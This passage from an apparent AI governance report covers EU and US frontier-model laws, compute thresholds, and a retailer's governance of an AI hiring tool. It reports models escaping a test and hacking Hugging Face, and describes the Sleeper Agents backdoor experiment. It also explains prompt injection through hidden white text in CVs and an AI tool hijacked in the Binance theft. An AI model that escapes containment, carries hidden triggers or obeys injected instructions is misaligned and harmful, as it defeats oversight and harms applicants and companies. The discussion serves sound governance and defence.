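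The process is thorough, but the developer defines its own risk tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office can challenge that judgement, and putting the limit in writing makes it harder for a company to relax it just before a launch. Two signatories could still follow the Code faithfully and reach different decisions about equally dangerous models.

### Four jobs inside the company

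Commitment 8 of the Code requires signatories to assign four responsibilities for this work internally and to give the people who hold them enough authority, staff and money.

| Responsibility | Typical holder | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, such as a risk committee | Supervise how the company manages systemic risk |
| Ownership | The executives who run research or products | Manage the risks that their own work creates, and lead the response to serious incidents |
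| Support and monitoring | Another executive, such as a chief risk officer | Help the owners and check their work |
| Assurance | The head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate | Tell the board whether the process is adequate |

The arrangement resembles how banks control financial risk. Its main purpose is to ensure that the people under pressure to launch a product aren't the only ones who judge its safety. The executive in charge of support and monitoring therefore can't also run the business activities that produce the risk.

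Suppose testers find, a week before release, that a model gives more help with a pathogen than anyone expected. The head of product is responsible for the problem and can't just hand it to a safety team. The chief risk officer, who has no sales target to meet, can question the proposed fix. The board committee needs to know early enough to postpone the release, and internal audit later checks whether the warning reached the right people in time.

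The Code also asks companies to let staff raise concerns without fear of retaliation. These measures make it more likely that bad news reaches someone with the power to act. But everyone in the table except an outside auditor works for the developer or sits on its board, and the Code calls for outside assurance only where appropriate. Commitment 8 therefore can't do much to restrain a company whose board and executives all want to take the same risk.

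### What the American laws require

California has no equivalent of the EU's lower tier. SB 53 focuses on "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. New York's definition is nearly identical, and neither definition covers discrimination in hiring.

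A large frontier developer in California must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it tests for catastrophic risk, responds to the results, secures unreleased weights and uses outside assessors. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model. The report must give basic facts such as languages, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must also summarise their risk assessments. Developers can meet the reporting requirement with a system card that contains the required information.

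The table also includes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, even though it isn't a law. President Trump and six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026.

| Instrument | Status | Companies covered | What they must do or have promised | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Binding since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with the fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework and model reports; report critical incidents within 15 days | Developers describe how they use outside assessors; no compulsory audit |
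| New York, RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Same compute and revenue tests | Publish similar documents; report incidents within 72 hours; file an ownership statement every two years | Similar to California |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Binding from 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Frontier developers, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Adopt a framework, publish model reports and report incidents | Compulsory independent audit every year |
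| White House Accord | Voluntary | The six signatories | Set up internal controls, monitoring and board oversight | Independent audits, also voluntary |

The reporting deadlines differ in both length and starting point. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that New York's 72 hours can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Both states allow only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A national developer will probably work to the shorter deadline everywhere, since it would make little sense to report an incident to New York and delay reporting it to California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) predicts that the three laws together will act as a de facto national standard,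 because developers offer the same models across the country.

Illinois differs most from the other two states in requiring a yearly audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the other states' laws. However, the audit tests whether a developer complies with the law, so an auditor may find that a developer fully followed a framework that was weak to begin with.

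That problem affects all three states. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends California's approach as a way to legislate with limited evidence, when acting too early may entrench rules that don't work and waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose it and allows public bodies to check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also supports compulsory transparency as the right starting point for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

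In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, after its own models escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, the state published recommendations that would replace much of the law's reliance on trust in developers with compulsory standards. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set a baseline for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. California's legislature would have to enact these proposals.

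Congress has bills of its own. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes an updated version of one, the FRONTIER Act, that would set a federal minimum and treat self-improving AI as a separate kind of catastrophic risk.

For now, the federal government relies on the Accord. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes it as leaving room for later legislation. The companies promised to protect against unintended access to systems, and Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'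 Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) stresses that the commitments are voluntary, so a signatory that dislikes its auditor's findings could leave without breaking any law.

### Frontier models below the frontier threshold

All these laws depend to some extent on compute, the American ones most of all. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

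The figure seems to include reinforcement learning, which now uses a good deal of computing power and which SB 53 counts, so an omission there would not explain it. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes later training. A commenter pointed out that "most" still leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have exceeded 10^26. The evidence for the clarification is second-hand, but Kaplan's main statement comes from the company itself.

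The legal result for a given model depends on how far below 10^26 it was, which Kaplan's statement leaves open.

| Training compute | In the EU | In California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^22 FLOP | Usually not a general-purpose model, unless it is broadly competent | Not a frontier model |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | A general-purpose model; systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates it | Not a frontier model |
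| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | A general-purpose model that the Act presumes to pose systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | The same presumption | A frontier model |

A Claude model on the third line would have five times the training compute of the EU's upper threshold and half that of California's. Anthropic would have to evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report incidents and keep it secure under the EU's rules, but in California it wouldn't have to publish a transparency report for the model or cover it in its safety framework.

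SB 53 would still cover Anthropic as a frontier developer if it had trained even one larger model. But most of the law's duties apply to particular frontier models, and it only encourages developers to report critical incidents involving smaller models. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, so the public may notice little difference today. These state laws would not require a less careful developer with an equally capable model to publish them.

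Wang and colleagues' objection that compute is a poor proxy for harm therefore has a concrete example. Compute may also become a worse proxy over time. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a developer could use 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 2028 to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2026. The rate is illustrative, but any steady improvement has the same effect on a fixed threshold.

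Compute still has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, from the size of the planned model and its data or from the number of chips and the length of the run, but can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists. SB 53 directs the state officials who review its definitions to look for definitions that let developers determine early and simply whether the law covers them, and that let outsiders verify the answer.

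Compute is harder to verify than its supporters suggest. Kaplan notes that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Outside analysts made this error even though they had chip counts, prices and benchmark results to work with. A regulator with access to the developer's records could produce a more accurate figure, but the public could not check it.

Developers have proposed other measures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power, so using it would avoid part of the problem with compute. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but sees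 drawbacks in using it as a limit. One difficulty is that pretraining loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, through which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to attack a computer network.

The best defence of compute is that it only needs to work as a first filter, which is how the EU uses it. A developer can rebut the presumption if its large model is weak, and the Commission can also designate smaller models that prove capable. To help find such models, the AI Office can request the technical documentation that the provider of a model at 5 × 10^24 FLOP has to keep. This works less well for open-source models, whose providers may be exempt, and designation may come only after release.

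California lacks that second step. No official can declare a model trained with less than 10^26 operations to be a frontier model, because the legislature removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's scope. The state's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions every year, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that only the legislature can adopt them. The argument for compute as a first filter therefore gives little support to SB 53, which also uses compute as the final test of whether a model is a frontier model.

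Kaplan's figures are also relevant to the EU's review of its own threshold. As more companies train models above 10^25, the Commission may want to raise the threshold tenfold to keep the upper tier small. That would match California's threshold but end the automatic presumption for most of the Claude models released in 2026. California's Department of Technology is due to make its first recommendation by 1 January 2027, and it could propose a lower threshold or a power to designate models by capability.

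## How a company governs the AI it uses

A retailer that buys a hiring tool needs to know how the tool treats job applicants and who in the company can switch it off. Enterprise AI governance is the set of policies, roles, checks and records that an organisation uses to settle such questions for every AI system it has. The compute thresholds that determine a developer's duties are little help with these questions.

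Much of this work is voluntary, because the laws on AI use cover only certain uses and don't tell a company how to organise itself. Two widely used documents help companies decide how to do that.

### What NIST and ISO supply

The US standards agency NIST published its free AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Nobody certifies compliance with it. It divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing means setting policies and deciding who is responsible, and it continues throughout. Mapping establishes what a system is for and whom it could affect. For the hiring tool, this might reveal that people returning from parental leave could score badly. Measuring would show how badly they score, and managing would mean changing the tool, limiting its use or abandoning it. The framework doesn't set a threshold for acceptable results, so the retailer has to decide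 what would be unacceptable.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures a company uses to govern its AI. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy, and the company must assess risks and effects on people, train staff, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify leaving any out. An outside auditor can then certify that the system meets the standard.

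NIST's framework is more useful for deciding what to ask about a particular tool, while ISO's standard does more to ensure that the company asks again the following year, even if the person who bought the tool has left.

To certify a company, an auditor checks that it follows a suitable process within a stated scope, which may cover only one office or product. If the hiring tool's vendor holds a certificate, the retailer learns that the vendor assesses risks and keeps records, but not that the tool's scores are fair. Similarly, the ISO/IEC 42001 certification that Anthropic announced in January 2025 concerned the company's management system, not the behaviour of any particular Claude model. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not create a legal presumption that a product complies with the AI Act. The European Parliament's research service notes that only the EU's harmonised standards can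 provide that presumption.

### Inventory, owner and classification

The retailer starts by listing every AI system it uses. Purchasing records will show the hiring tool, but not the free chatbot into which a shop manager pastes CVs, or the AI feature that a payroll supplier added in an update. So the retailer also has to ask its staff and check which AI services its network connects to. For each system, it records the purpose, the supplier, the underlying model and version, the data the system receives and any other software the system can operate. The retailer will need the version if it later has to work out which applicants a faulty update affected.

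Each system needs a named owner. For the hiring tool, the head of recruitment is a better choice than the head of IT, because the owner must be able to judge whether the shortlists are good and to send recruiters back to reading applications by hand. Under the EU's Code of Practice, frontier developers split such work among several executives and a board committee. A retailer with 40 shops can't do that for every tool, but it can ask somebody outside recruitment to check the owner's conclusions.

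The retailer then classifies each use. The AI Act treats the following uses very differently.

| Use | Class under the AI Act | Main consequence for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | High-risk | Duties under Article 26 |
| Scoring customers' creditworthiness for a store card | High-risk | Article 26, plus an impact assessment under Article 27 |
| Reading shoppers' emotions through cameras to choose adverts | High-risk, with a duty to disclose | A notice under Article 50, plus Article 26 |
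| Reading shop workers' emotions through the same cameras | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | The retailer must not do it |
| Answering customers' questions with a chatbot | Subject to transparency rules | The chatbot's provider has to build in a notice that it is AI |
| Writing slogans for shop windows | No special class | Only the general duty to support AI literacy |

Two of these uses involve the same cameras, so even after approving a product, the retailer has to classify it again when somebody proposes a new use.

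The legal risk classes are too narrow to be a company's only measure of risk. A system that forecasts demand may fall outside the special classes, but one bad forecast before Christmas could cost a retailer more than poor hiring shortlists would in a year.

### Before the tool affects anyone

Before buying, the owner should write down which problem the tool is meant to solve and what the company would do without it. If recruiters fall behind only in November and December, paying temporary staff to read applications may be cheaper than governing a high-risk system all year. The owner should also identify who could lose out and decide, before testing, which results would stop the purchase.

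The vendor may have good test results from other customers, but their applicants and jobs may differ from the retailer's, so the retailer should test the tool on its own data. Suppose it runs 1,000 of last year's applications through the tool without letting the scores affect anyone. The tool shortlists 160 of the 800 applicants with unbroken work histories (20 per cent), but only 20 of the 200 with career gaps (10 per cent). The ratio between the two rates is 0.5. American regulators have long used the "four-fifths rule", which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign when the groups differ by race, sex or ethnic origin. Having a career gap isn't a protected characteristic, but more women than men take long breaks to care for children, so the retailer should also compare the scores by sex.

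The number of applications matters as much as the ratio. At a shop with 100 applications and the same rates, the tool would shortlist 16 of 80 people from one group and 2 of 20 from the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The retailer has to pool data from many shops to tell whether the difference is real.

The retailer can't judge the tool's accuracy against its past hiring decisions, because it doesn't know how the people it rejected would have performed. Its recruiters may also have been prejudiced, and a tool that matched all their decisions would reproduce that prejudice. The retailer would do better to have several experienced recruiters assess a random sample of applications without seeing the tool's scores, and then to examine the cases where their assessments differ from the scores.

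Testing for bias by ethnicity or disability requires sensitive data that EU privacy law normally restricts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave deployers a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. They may use the data only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The retailer would have to protect the records, delete them after correcting the bias and keep them from other parties. It could tell the vendor that disabled applicants score lower, but couldn't send the records behind that finding.

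The amendment doesn't require deployers to look for bias, so a company that would rather not know about it can skip this test. Discrimination law still applies to the retailer's decisions.

Human oversight works only if recruiters have a realistic chance to overrule the tool. A recruiter with 300 ranked applications and one hour will probably read the first 20, so the ranking in effect determines the outcome for the other 280. The retailer can require recruiters to read some low-scoring applications, give them time to do so and record how often they overrule the ranking. If they never overrule it in several thousand cases, they have probably stopped checking.

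Finally, the retailer limits what the tool can access. The tool has to read applications and job descriptions, but it doesn't need payroll records or permission to send rejection letters. Applicants can hide instructions in a CV, for instance in white text on a white background, to make the model rank them first. This is called prompt injection. If the tool can only read applications and produce scores, a successful attack gets someone an undeserved interview. If it can also open and send email, the same attack might expose other applicants' data.

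### Monitoring, incidents and retirement

After launch, the owner keeps measuring the shortlisting rates, the recruiters' corrections and the complaints. The rates can change because the tool has changed or because, for example, a new advertisement has attracted different applicants. The retailer can tell which by rescoring the same set of old applications every month. If those scores stay the same while the live results shift, the applicants have probably changed. If the scores move by more than their usual variation, something in the tool has changed.

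An incident plan sets out who can suspend the tool, whom they tell and how recruitment continues without it. If the tool turns out to treat parental leave as a career gap, the retailer has to correct it, find the people wrongly rejected and reconsider them while the jobs are still open. It can do this only if it kept the scores and version numbers.

A company should also plan how it will retire an AI tool. When the retailer replaces its tool, it should close the tool's accounts, remove its connections to other software and decide what happens to the applicants' data. It can't delete all of the data, because a rejected applicant may complain months later.

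### The Binance theft and AI as an insider

Access limits are easy to neglect because a tool with broad permissions is more convenient. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). Binance's investigation found that the attackers had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of the company's AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the hijacking was the only new element in the attack and that the attackers could have carried out the other steps without AI.

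If Segal is right, better model safeguards would have dealt with only part of the problem. A model's developer can train it to resist malicious instructions, but doesn't know which accounts a customer will connect it to and can't require two people to approve a large transfer. Only the company that runs the tool controls those things. AI governance also can't replace ordinary security, since the fake job interviews in this theft were meant to trick people.

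In the same month, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that a company should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who could make a mistake or fall under somebody else's control (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, 2026). Under this approach, an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task.

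Under this proposal, the retailer would give the hiring tool its own account instead of letting it use a recruiter's, record what the tool does, and require a person to approve anything hard to undo. The proposal is sensible, and companies already have most of the systems it requires because they limit what employees can do in much the same way. But Microsoft sells both AI and security software, so it would profit if customers took the advice.

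The comparison also has limits. A faulty tool can make the same mistake in all 40 shops on the same afternoon, while a careless recruiter affects only one shop's applicants. An employee can face dismissal or prosecution, but the retailer can only restrict a model or stop using it. Both differences are reasons to give the tool less freedom than a person in the same job.

### What EU law requires of users

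The AI Act turns parts of this programme into legal duties for deployers of high-risk systems. These duties apply to hiring tools from December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists them all, beginning with the duty to follow the provider's instructions for using the system. If the vendor states in the instructions that the scores are unreliable for applications in Polish, the retailer can't use them for those applications and later blame the vendor.

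The retailer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so it can't leave the job to a trainee who isn't allowed to overrule the ranking. If the retailer controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. For example, it controls the application form, so it would be at fault if the form had no space for experience gained abroad.

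Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system. If the retailer has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the tool and inform the vendor or distributor and the supervising authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, the retailer must immediately tell the vendor first and then the authorities. Under the Act, serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination caused by the tool could qualify.

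The retailer must keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent it controls them. If the vendor stores the logs on its own servers, the retailer may have none to keep, so it should arrange access before it needs to investigate a complaint.

Employers must inform workers' representatives and affected workers before they use a high-risk system in the workplace. That duty doesn't cover outside job applicants, but a separate paragraph requires deployers to tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems.

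Article 26 doesn't require an inventory, a trial on the retailer's own data or a comparison of results between groups. A retailer could follow the instructions and keep its logs without finding out whether the tool works well for its shops. This is the main reason to treat the article as a minimum.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended Act, lists these deployers as public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The duty therefore covers few private companies, and the retailer does not need an assessment for its hiring tool. A city council that used the same tool to hire librarians would need one. The retailer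 would also need one if it used AI to score applicants for its store card.

The assessment has to describe how and how often the organisation will use the system, who may be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The deployer sends the results to the supervising authority and updates the assessment when circumstances change. It can reuse parts of the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law requires for risky processing of personal data. The retailer will probably have to carry out a privacy assessment for the hiring tool anyway, which partly fills the gap in Article 27. But these assessments can easily focus on data handling, and the retailer has to make sure that its own also covers who gets the jobs.

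Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, AI-generated publications on matters of public interest, and the use of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain the scope of these duties. The guidelines aren't binding, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

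The hiring tool requires none of these disclosures, but a recruitment video with a realistic synthetic version of the chief executive would need a label. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, gives another retail example, a shop that must put up a clear notice because it uses cameras to analyse customers' expressions and choose adverts for them. Citing the law firm Morgan Lewis, the article also reports that providers of older systems that generate content had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, but deployers got no extra time.

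Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. The EU weakened this requirement in July 2026, partly because of the burden on smaller companies. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but the law states that they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

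A short course on the company's chatbot rules may now be enough for most of the retailer's staff, but the recruiters who oversee the hiring tool will need more once Article 26 applies, because it requires them to be competent and trained.

### Colorado and California

In 2024, Colorado passed an AI law that would have required many companies to run a governance programme partly modelled on NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. The law never took effect. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that, according to the law firm Davis Polk, left out the compulsory risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care.

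The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), deals mainly with what companies must tell people. It covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a decision about employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The hiring tool clearly qualifies, even if a recruiter makes the final choice.

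The retailer would have to disclose that it uses the tool, and a prominent public notice is enough. If it rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language and explain how to request more information, including the tool's name, version and developer. The applicant can have factual errors in the data corrected, but not a score. The applicant can also ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, and must look at the underlying evidence and not simply defer to the tool. The retailer has to keep records for at least three years.

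Colorado no longer requires a governance programme, but a company without one will find these duties hard to meet. The retailer can't tell an applicant which version of the tool scored an application in March if it has no inventory of its AI tools and no record of updates.

Colorado's law treats the vendor as a developer because it sells the tool for hiring. The company behind the general-purpose model usually doesn't count as a developer, unless it designs or markets its model as a component for decisions like hiring. Like the EU's high-risk rules, the law regulates how AI is used and mostly does not regulate the underlying model.

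According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), until 2030 the attorney general must give companies 60 days to correct a violation before taking action, if it can be corrected. The statute does not require this for knowing or repeated violations.

The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it. The Colorado Attorney General's Office took comments on its draft rules until 26 October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The attorney general had promised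 to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that the promise isn't binding and leaves the phrase undefined. The objection is fair, given that the rules may appear only weeks before they apply. Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules.

California's rules on automated decisions, which also cover hiring, take effect on the same day as Colorado's law but have a much higher threshold for coverage. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only when a system substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. The rules also exempt many smaller businesses, while Colorado's law applies to companies of any size.

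| | EU AI Act | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the rules cover the hiring tool | When its intended purpose is selecting applicants | When its output materially influences the decision | When it substantially replaces human decision-making |
| Notice | Workers, their representatives and applicants | A prominent public notice can be enough | A detailed notice when or before the business collects the data |
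| After a rejection | A right to an explanation in certain cases | A description within 30 days, correction of facts and human review where commercially reasonable | Access to information about the decision, and an opt-out beforehand or an appeal afterwards, with exceptions for hiring |
| Start date for hiring | 2 December 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

If recruiters in both states study the ranked list, read the applications and make their own choices, Colorado's law applies but California's rules do not. If the retailer's software automatically rejects everyone below a cut-off score, both apply. California's approach rewards companies that keep people properly involved, but it also gives them a reason to describe a hurried glance at a list as human involvement. Colorado's broader test avoids that problem but covers many more tools.

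California generally requires a business to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the state drops this requirement for a tool that only assesses whether applicants can do the job, if the tool works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. To rely on this exception, the retailer would need evidence that its tool meets both conditions, which it could get from the test on its own applications.

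### How many organisations have such programmes

Surveys give very different impressions of how far organisations have got with AI governance. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, from the professional association IAPP and the software company Credo AI, drew on more than 670 respondents in 45 countries and territories. It found that 77 per cent of organisations were working on AI governance. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* used Ponemon Institute research on 600 organisations that suffered data breaches between March 2024 and February 2025. It found that 63 per cent had no AI governance policy or were still developing one.

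The two figures don't necessarily conflict. A company drafting its first policy counts as working on governance in the IAPP's survey and as lacking a finished policy in IBM's. The samples also differ. People who answer a survey from a governance association probably work for companies that take the subject seriously, while IBM's sample contains only companies that had a breach. Credo AI and IBM both sell AI governance software, so both benefit if companies consider the subject urgent.

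Neither survey shows what share of all businesses has a working programme, and both predate the rapid spread of AI agents in 2026. When the surveys were done, many organisations had probably started building a programme, but far fewer had finished.

IBM's report also supports the emphasis on access limits. Of the organisations that reported a breach of an AI model or application, 97 per cent lacked proper access controls for AI. Only 13 per cent of the sample, or roughly 80 organisations, reported such a breach, so the exact percentage is less reliable than the general pattern.

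### What the retailer can't check

Even with a careful programme, the retailer can examine the model only from the outside. It can't inspect the training data to see whether, for example, the model learned from old advertisements that described shop managers as men. Colorado requires the vendor to describe the categories of data used for training, but only "to the extent known", and a vendor that built its tool on another company's model may know very little. The retailer can test whether the tool prefers men for managers' jobs, but it can find only the biases it thinks to test for.

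Hidden capabilities are even harder to test for. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. A customer who tested such a model only with prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the experiment doesn't show that commercial models contain anything similar, but it does show why a thousand good results on old applications can't rule out bad behaviour under conditions that the test didn't include.

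The retailer may also not know when the model changes. Colorado's law requires vendors to tell deployers within a reasonable time about material updates, which expressly include changes to a model's parameters. But a vendor that uses a model through an API can pass on only what it learns from the developer or notices itself. Rescoring the fixed set of old applications would reveal a large shift in scores, though usually not its cause, and could miss a change that affects only a few unusual applicants. If the scores change and the vendor can't explain why, the retailer can suspend the tool and have its recruiters read the applications.

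## When a user or fine-tuner takes on a developer's duties

A retailer that uses the hiring tool as the vendor supplied it is a deployer. If the retailer alters the tool, puts its own name on it or uses it for a new purpose, it may become a provider, with much heavier duties. The AI Act has two separate routes to that status, and companies often confuse them because both use the term "provider". A company can become the provider of a high-risk system without changing the model, because that status depends largely on what the system is for. It normally becomes the provider of a general-purpose model by changing the model a great deal, whatever the model's purpose.

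### Three ways to become a system provider

The European Commission's *Article 25*, the official online text of the provision, lists three situations in which a deployer or any other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk.
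- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general chatbot, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The retailer could meet the first condition by presenting the vendor's tool as its own, even without changing any code. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, explain the rule by the trust that a brand attracts, since a company that puts its name on a system presents itself as responsible for it. This is the only one of the three situations in which the Act expressly lets a contract allocate the duties differently.

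A new provider has to make sure the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. It also has to put the system through a conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets those requirements. A retailer in this position would have to write the instructions for use, which it previously only had to follow. The vendor stops being the provider of that particular system but remains the provider of the copies it sells to others.

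### What makes a modification substantial

Under the Act, a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. The same change can therefore be substantial for one hiring tool but not for another, depending on what each provider's initial assessment covered.

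In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) applies the definition to a retailer much like the one in this example. The vendor had its tool assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses the tool to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification because the purpose, the data and the functions have all changed.

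Schnurr then changes one thing at a time, and the answers become less clear. The retailer might use the unaltered tool for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or adjust the scoring weights and the cut-off on the vendor's settings page. Or the vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one.

A vendor that builds a settings page must expect customers to use it, so changes within the range it tested should not count. Retraining can also be routine if the vendor planned for it and limited how far the results may shift. The Act expressly makes such an exception for systems that continue to learn after their release. It is less clear whether using the tool for every vacancy counts. Both uses are recruitment, but a tool assessed only on applications from shop assistants may rank accountants badly. If the vendor replaces the model, it may need a new conformity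 assessment, but the retailer stays a deployer because it has changed nothing.

Vendors can choose how broad to make the initial assessment, and customers should check its scope before they buy. A broad assessment costs the vendor more but leaves customers free to adapt the tool. If the assessment is narrow, a customer that goes beyond its scope may take on the provider's duties. That customer wouldn't have to repeat all the work, because the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, which Schnurr cites, allows a company to reuse tests and documents for whatever the modification doesn't affect.

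Small updates can also add up. Suppose the shortlisting rate for applicants with career gaps starts at 95 per cent of the rate for everyone else, and each of eight updates lowers that ratio by two percentage points. No single update looks important, but the ratio ends at 79 per cent, just below the four-fifths mark. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office could require a periodic check of whether many minor changes together amount to a substantial one, provided the benefit justifies the extra paperwork. The suggestion is useful, and it goes against the interests of some companies that supported CERRE's series of papers, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which update their products constantly.

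### A general chatbot turned to hiring

The third situation in Article 25 is the easiest to enter by accident. Suppose the retailer has no hiring tool but pays for a general-purpose chatbot for all its staff. If it builds a process in which the chatbot ranks a batch of CVs against a job description and returns a shortlist, it has given the system a high-risk purpose and becomes its provider, even if nobody retrains the model.

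Hacker and Holweg read the rule more broadly: a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system as soon as its HR department uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few candidates, even if a person checks the results. They consider the rule clear and easy to avoid triggering, provided staff know which uses are high-risk.

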